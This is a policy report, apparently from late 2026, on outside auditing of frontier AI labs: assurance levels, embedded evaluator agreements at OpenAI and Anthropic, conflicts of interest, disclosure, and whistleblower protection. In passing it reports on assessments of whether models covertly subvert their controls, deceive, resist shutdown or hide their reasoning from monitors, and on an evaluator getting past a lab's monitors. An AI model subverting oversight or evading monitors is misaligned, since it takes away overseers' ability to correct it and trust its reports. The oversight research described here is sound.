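- AAL-2: Auditors see more non-public material, depend less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company. Tracing decisions and interviewing staff would probably take months. Readers could have more confidence in how the company manages risk, though a careful deception might still succeed.
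- AAL-3: Auditors take much less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. They would probably need lasting access, because a single visit could hardly cover so much.
- AAL-4: Auditors verify continuously and can rule out any deception by the company that is large enough to matter. They would have to be able to notice, for example, a training run that nobody had told them about.

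Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. AAL-4 also requires more than a financial audit. Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no major misstatement, and they accept that they may miss a well-planned fraud.

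For now, the practical choice is between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and the difference is large. On 27 June OpenAI's responders let the cyber evaluation continue after an alert. An AAL-1 audit of the model would probably not have covered how staff handle alerts, but an AAL-2 audit would have given someone a reason to ask who can stop an evaluation and what instructions they have.

### The promise of employee-like access

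On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first proposal was that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Amodei also wanted the labs to agree on common standards, and thought permanent evaluators would help by verifying what each company was doing.

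Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman replied that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outsiders in for short periods. METR's researcher had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and security for the Frontier Risk Report. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring system, separate from the Hugging Face investigation. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises.

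OpenAI received a 61-page report on the flaws METR and Redwood found. The public had to wait until 22 October for a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not judge how much was missing. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

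On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator under the new pledge would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the work as attacking models to expose their flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. In the announcement, Anthropic also promises that embedded evaluators can follow decisions about training and deployment, speak directly to employees and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

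Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive, as Anthropic planned to name other evaluators within weeks and Accenture would do similar work for other AI developers.

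### Who controls the report

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

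The companies' main concern was that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Someone who works inside a lab for months may learn how it trains its models, which is very valuable to competitors, and may later work for one of them. Details of the lab's monitoring could also help an attacker. The negotiators discussed having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time. Technology companies routinely impose confidentiality on outside firms, so the labs' requests were not unusual for their industry.

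The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, how a lab rewards its models during training is commercially valuable and may also explain why a model deceives people. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

In a public letter in September, evaluators had asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers had signed it by the time of the Reuters report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, warned that labs can influence reports without editing them, because evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". METR's admission about the drafting of its Hugging Face report partly supports her warning.

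Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. That right of approval is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, although a probation period is understandable. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty would have less freedom than METR.

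OpenAI replied that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But METR and Redwood did not have that freedom when they published their summary of the monitoring review two weeks later. The terms for that review dated from the summer, so OpenAI may have changed its practice since.

Barring evaluators from serving two labs at once would also limit labs' choice of evaluators, since very few organisations are qualified. METR alone worked with four companies on its Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator tied to one lab would depend on it more heavily and could not compare it with its competitors. Labs could protect most of their secrets by applying the rule to individual researchers instead of whole organisations.

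### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. The blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. The assessment examines four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during in-house use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

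METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, and will use its methods to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

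The table compares these engagements with Anthropic's partnership with Faculty. "Unclear" marks terms that the companies do not seem to have settled or published.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Question | Could models subvert their controls, and would OpenAI notice? | What misbehaviour in one large training run did OpenAI miss? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What do models' internal workings reveal during training? | Are the models and safeguards safe, and does Anthropic keep its commitments? |
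| Staff | Six | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI must approve each person | Unclear | Unclear |
| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear; both companies plan five years of investment |
| Systems | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Promised access comparable to an employee's |
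| Employees | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Direct conversations promised |
| Redaction right | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only | Some findings; mainly advises OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |
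| Payment | Unclear | METR accepts no funding from AI companies | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Unclear | Anthropic pays |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most candid of the parties' announcements. It states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused.

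Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI keeps in-house, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If it found a serious problem in one, it could not tell the public. The board's Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI's strongest internal overseer, will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so it will have information that management has not filtered. Transluce can also complain to the committee about access or redactions.

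Critics focused on assessors' access to staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list can contact Apollo's team, but Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule may well deter employees from raising complaints about management. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read Slack, the staff messaging system.

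OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that no standards exist yet. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" from which the company was quietly retreating. Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its access supports him on the facts.

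### What Apollo may say about the gaps

Apollo can't require OpenAI to show it everything. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because the data could look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. In return, Apollo can state publicly which questions it could not assess and how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

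Apollo can't publish a claim from an interview on the employee's word alone. If an employee says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo must either establish this independently or ask OpenAI to state formally that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain what it means for the conclusions.

Similarly, financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Investors treat this as a warning, so companies try to avoid it. Apollo's right could put the same pressure on OpenAI, especially if a report listed several refusals on one subject. But OpenAI might also have an innocent reason to refuse, and readers would find it hard to tell whether it did.

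Apollo can also report only the gaps it knows about. If nobody mentions a document and the assessors can't search for it, they won't know to list it among the things they couldn't see. This is the main practical argument for employee-like access, since employees come across things nobody meant to show them. An assessor working from an agreed list mostly sees what somebody has selected. METR had this problem with OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

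Access to training data can also change how evaluators interpret a good result. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Only the training records can show whether the lab trained the model to pass that kind of test.

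### How much assurance the engagements provide

None of the five engagements fully matches an assurance level, but their published terms allow a rough placement.

Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closest to AAL-2. Apollo will study training, in-house use and monitoring together for four months, and it can refuse to rely on an employee's statement that it can't confirm. But OpenAI chooses most of the evidence and witnesses, and Apollo examines only one kind of risk. It seems fair to describe the arrangement as AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2.

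METR's first assessment fits AAL-1. METR has valuable freedom to set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within a single training run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. METR had suggested that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which could examine more of how the company works, but they have not yet settled its scope.

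Transluce's six-week project also fits AAL-1, because it covers a selected set of OpenAI's tests. The follow-up planned for early 2027 would last about eight weeks and cover how test results influence decisions to release a model, which is one of the company-level questions of AAL-2.

Goodfire's work is hard to place on the scale because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. It may still matter technically, because it gives outsiders a kind of white-box access they have lacked. But a consultant who helps repair a system has a different job from an auditor who reports on it, and thezvi reasonably compares the arrangement to contract work.

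The access Anthropic describes for Faculty would reach AAL-2 if Anthropic provided it, since it covers decisions, staff and safety commitments. Outsiders cannot tell whether Faculty will have that access in practice until the two companies publish their terms.

thezvi notes that none of the four engagements at OpenAI covers whether the company keeps its own commitments, the task Amodei put first when he described embedded evaluators. An assessor with this job could have made the same checks on the Astra release as an internal audit team. METR also wanted its proposed assessments to include analysis of incidents inside labs, but OpenAI's agreement does not provide for that.

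The four engagements also leave out most of the risks that Brundage and colleagues list. They concentrate on unintended behaviour by models and do not cover, for example, the theft of weights or the versions OpenAI supplies to the military. The narrow focus makes sense because this was a pilot with small teams and misalignment was the main problem of the summer. The four reports are favourable, but they do not assess OpenAI as a whole.

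By the start of December, none of the four assessors seems to have published findings from these agreements, and Transluce's team was only due to begin that month. Faculty does not appear to have published any results either. The closest thing to a published result at Anthropic was METR's autumn review of the company's pace of development.

### Who pays, and what else they sell

Anthropic pays Faculty directly because it considers the work too urgent to wait for a better arrangement. It told AFP that money for evaluators should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

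Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern than the fee. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture that sells projects based on Claude, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained in Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). On the published facts, Accenture does not meet the condition in the researchers' letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier labs.

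Choosing Accenture still has advantages. It can recruit and train evaluators on a scale that no nonprofit in the field can match, and with annual revenue of roughly $70 billion it would survive losing Anthropic's fees. But this kind of conflict of interest has already proved harmful in financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by forbidding auditors to sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, though the two had separated before Enron failed.

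METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies or their executives and intends to use its own funds for any embedded work at Anthropic. Donors fund it, and in 2024 the Audacious Project, which gathers large philanthropic gifts, arranged about $17 million for it. That sum is large for a nonprofit but less than 1% of what Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest together.

Although METR relies on donations, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. Such ties are common in a small field and should be disclosed. They have not obviously made METR lenient toward Anthropic, since METR published the finding that its researcher had got past the company's monitors.

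METR depends on labs more for access than for money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model reports from April 2025 to September 2026, five of them done in partnership with the developer. The sixth covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, and involved no company.

The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thezvi writes that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could achieve more on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is independent, but an evaluator has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day offer billions of dollars to buy it.

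### Making evaluators more independent

Under pooled funding, every lab would pay into a common fund according to a fixed formula, and an independent body would choose and pay the evaluators. A lab could then no longer reward a friendly evaluator or drop a critical one. Economists tested a version of this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat from 2009 to 2011. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central pool paid them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

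The experiment changed several things at once, so pooled funding alone might achieve less. AI evaluators' findings would also be harder to recheck than pollution readings. Still, the result suggests that the same auditors can behave much better under different incentives. The main obstacle in AI is that a lab can leave a voluntary pool.

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with labs. Standard contract terms would stop labs from shopping around for the most accommodating auditor. People moving between a lab and an auditor, in either direction, would face a waiting period. This would be the most burdensome rule, because evaluators need to recruit from the labs, where much of the expertise is. A short ban on examining one's former employer would be less burdensome and would address most of the danger.

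They also recommend an accreditation programme, with different grades of certificate and endorsements for specialities. Above it would be an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, employ people who contributed to this proposal, so they would be helping to design the rules for their own profession. That is normal when a profession is new, but it is a good reason for the government to have the final word on the standards. AFP reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight.

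Publishing the terms of each engagement would take little effort. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did this and listed the requests a lab had refused, readers could compare labs, and the next evaluator could ask for the best terms anyone had obtained. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice, which would matter most to small nonprofits that could not afford a lawsuit.

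Labs will accept stricter audits more readily if customers or insurers demand them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of their purchases, with especially strong requirements in health and defence. This could still be compatible with the Pentagon's aim of using new models within 30 days of release, because much of a company audit does not depend on any particular model. Auditors could finish that part before the release and leave a shorter check for the new model.

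## What companies publish and what employees can report

Without an auditor inside a company's lab, outsiders depend on what the company publishes and what its employees are willing to tell them. The company chooses what to publish, and it can dismiss employees who disclose more than it wants.

### What goes into a system card

A typical system card describes in general terms how the lab trained the model and explains the main safeguards. It reports tests for dangerous abilities, refusal of harmful requests and misbehaviour such as deception, and often summarises outside evaluators' findings. The lab's staff write the card, and no American regulator has to approve it, although California can penalise materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Cards usually leave out the model's size, most details of its training data, the pass marks for the tests and any disagreement among staff.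 They describe the model only as it was at release.

A periodic risk report covers a company's models and controls at a given time, so it can include models that customers never see. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 commits it to publishing such reports regularly. A good report presents an argument about what the models could do, what would stop them, and how much risk remains. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's first pilot report, on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. Working largely from evidence that Anthropic supplied, METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. Few system cards get a public review of this kind.

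### Sorting OpenAI's claims about Astra

OpenAI made its main safety claims about GPT-6 Astra in the model's system card and in announcements during the same week.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What rests on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is far better at cyberattacks than its predecessor | A good deal: AISI has tested it and also found it very capable | The results on OpenAI's own set of 20 recent flaws |
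| It refuses 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help | Customers can try requests of their own, though OpenAI may ban them for it | The exact figure, and whether the requests were hard enough |
| It never tried to reach systems outside its task in a test with decoy targets | Researchers can build a similar test for the released model | Whether Astra recognised OpenAI's test, and how it behaves in-house |
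| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than earlier models' | Researchers can measure how well it reasons without writing anything down | How much the change weakens OpenAI's own monitoring |
| Monitors look for misuse and can stop the model mid-task | Very little: customers notice only when a monitor interrupts them | How much misuse the monitors miss |

Outsiders can check much of what OpenAI claims about Astra's abilities by trying the model, but they can check much less about the safeguards that OpenAI's decision to release it depended on.

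The claim about the chain of thought is the most believable of the five because it counts against OpenAI's own product. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes OpenAI's admission in the card of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and cites an independent test that supports it. In that test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing out any steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

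The likely cause is a change in design. A language model normally passes information forward through a series of layers to produce each piece of text. In Astra, some information goes back through earlier layers, so the model can do more of its thinking before it writes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the chain of calculations behind each piece of text was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders can't confirm that without seeing the design, which OpenAI guards closely.

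### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by researchers at Stanford University, scores 13 companies on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The indicators cover how a company built its model (including data, labour and computing power), the model's abilities and risks, and what happens after release. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers prepared the other six. Companies could respond to their initial scores before the researchers finalised them.

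| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The fall in the average since 2024 exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers redesigned the indicators for 2025 and added companies that had not cooperated. Every company in the 2024 edition had submitted a report. But Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all lost points while IBM gained 31 on the new indicators, so a company willing to disclose could still score well. No newer edition seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026.

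IBM's score is the highest in the index's history, but it shows only that IBM discloses a lot. A company can earn a point for clearly describing a weak practice, and the researchers do not inspect the company to confirm its answers. IBM also does not compete to build the most advanced models, so it has fewer secrets of the kind OpenAI protects. A low score is more informative. xAI tied for last in the index and also did badly in Stelling and colleagues' review of safety frameworks, so readers have little information for judging its models.

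### What employees sign and whom they can tell

Employees know things that no card contains, but most have signed confidentiality agreements. Labs need these to protect trade secrets, but the terms can go much further. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

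In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to drop agreements that bar staff from criticising the company over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked labs to protect people who went public after other channels had failed.

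SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff who work on the most serious risks. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform its directors at least every quarter. This makes it harder to lose a warning, but managers can still reject it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by House Democrats citing the New York Times, as described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The two employees seem to have been right, since OpenAI reported in late October that its new monitors, in a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30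 hours ahead.

### Which disclosures the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking. That leaves a gap in AI, where much of what worries employees is legal. The main rules treat the gap differently:

| Rule | Who it protects | Protected recipients | Lawful but dangerous conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general labour law | Employees | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Mostly not covered |
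| SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Covered if it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants | The company's channel and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Mostly not covered, except conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules |
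| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Covered if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 goes further than most laws by protecting employees who report a danger without showing that anyone broke a rule. But the danger must meet the law's demanding definition of a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices that someone has switched off a monitor may not qualify, because assessing risk is not her job. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who takes a concern to a journalist or to an evaluator such as METR.

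The EU's directive covers a narrower range of subjects but lets people report to a wider range of recipients. Staff can go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. The directive has protected reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It would not protect someone who reported a lawful training run because they thought it was reckless, unless the conduct undermined the Act's purpose.

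New York's attorney general, Letitia James, opened a confidential portal for AI workers in September 2026, according to *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026). A portal gives workers somewhere to send a warning, but it does not by itself give them a right to keep their jobs.

The federal bill would close much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It covers breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology, and a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, lists 22 supporting groups and argues that confidentiality agreements deter disclosures to Congress. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026,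 a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and it will lapse in January if Congress does not act.

Even with a good law, it is hard for employees to prove why they were dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. SB 53 helps a little. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person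 anyway.

### People with security clearances

A lab employee who works on classified networks can commit a crime by telling a reporter what happens there, even if what happens is very dangerous. The employee can lawfully report it mainly to inspectors general, congressional committees and officials with the right clearance.

On paper, defence contractors' employees have one advantage over their civilian colleagues, because a federal law protects them if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. They can report it to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the Pentagon officials who manage the contract, or their own management, as long as they handle classified details properly. Staff on intelligence contracts come under separate rules.

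For employees with security clearances, the main vulnerability is that they can lose the clearance and, with it, the ability to do their job. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have generally declined to review whether an agency was right to withdraw a clearance. Agencies may not withdraw one as punishment for a lawful report, but appeals are normally heard within the executive branch.

Most civil servants have their own whistleblower law. According to Capitol Releases, Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden want to make retaliation easier to prove for government employees who report problems as part of their normal duties. These employees could include a Pentagon tester who finds that an AI targeting system fails. In Europe, the directive leaves classified information to national law.

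### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was working on an agreement between labs to keep chains of thought readable. All three had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its investigators asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt,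 then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in the researchers' letter and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks, since a man had been arrested a few weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging its meetings, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

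The researchers deny sharing any confidential information outside the company, and each reports a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says it told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal on monitoring, but says he removed company secrets from it and had permission to discuss it. Wang says OpenAI's only stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the access was not the problem.

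Nobody outside OpenAI knows what information the company thinks the three mishandled or whether any of them were connected to the leak. Greenblatt and the researchers deny being the source. Korbak says he received nothing in writing. Twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, but no reply seems to be public. The published evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI punished dissent or enforced a legitimate rule. A company may dismiss people for giving away secrets, but if it won't describe the offence even in general terms, the remaining staff can't tell which conversations could get them dismissed.

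Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. In their open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and to preserve "open and transparent" discussion between its researchers and others, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI agreed with these recommendations and signed its agreements with four assessors in November, so it did not end outside assessment after the dismissals.

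SB 53 might protect the researchers' warnings to executives and directors, if the researchers reasonably believed that hard-to-monitor models posed a danger large enough for the law to cover. It would not protect their conversations with METR or Greenblatt. A clear rule from the employer would do more to help employees cooperate with outsiders in ordinary cases. Anthropic adopted one in October, when it gave METR staff broad access to its systems. Under that rule, Anthropic employees should share information with METR staff, except in listed categories such as model design. That exception could hide the kind of change that worried the OpenAI researchers, but employees know what they can't share.

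Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is close to right for incidents without an outside victim, but slightly too strong as a general claim. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, announced it before OpenAI knew about its own part in it.

### Letters, resignations and military contracts

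On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the total later reached nearly 1,400, which Wang guessed was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees.

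The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagreed about what should follow. Dario Amodei signed, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore weak evidence that staff can force management to do something it opposes. It is better evidence that many insiders, including some who run the labs, thought competition would stop any one company from slowing down alone.

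The idea spread quickly. In early September, the lead writers of three state AI laws called on the labs to coordinate their pace, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Around the same time, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him. His resignation drew lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Amodei published his essay on pacing within days. The labs had also just suffered a string of incidents, so it is impossible to say how much the statement or the resignation contributed. The White House Accord that followed does not provide the tools the signers had asked for.

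Protests over military contracts are a harder test because management wanted the business. In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use term anyway, and Google joined the classified agreements in May. OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance in March, but by then it was also under heavy public criticism.

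In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.
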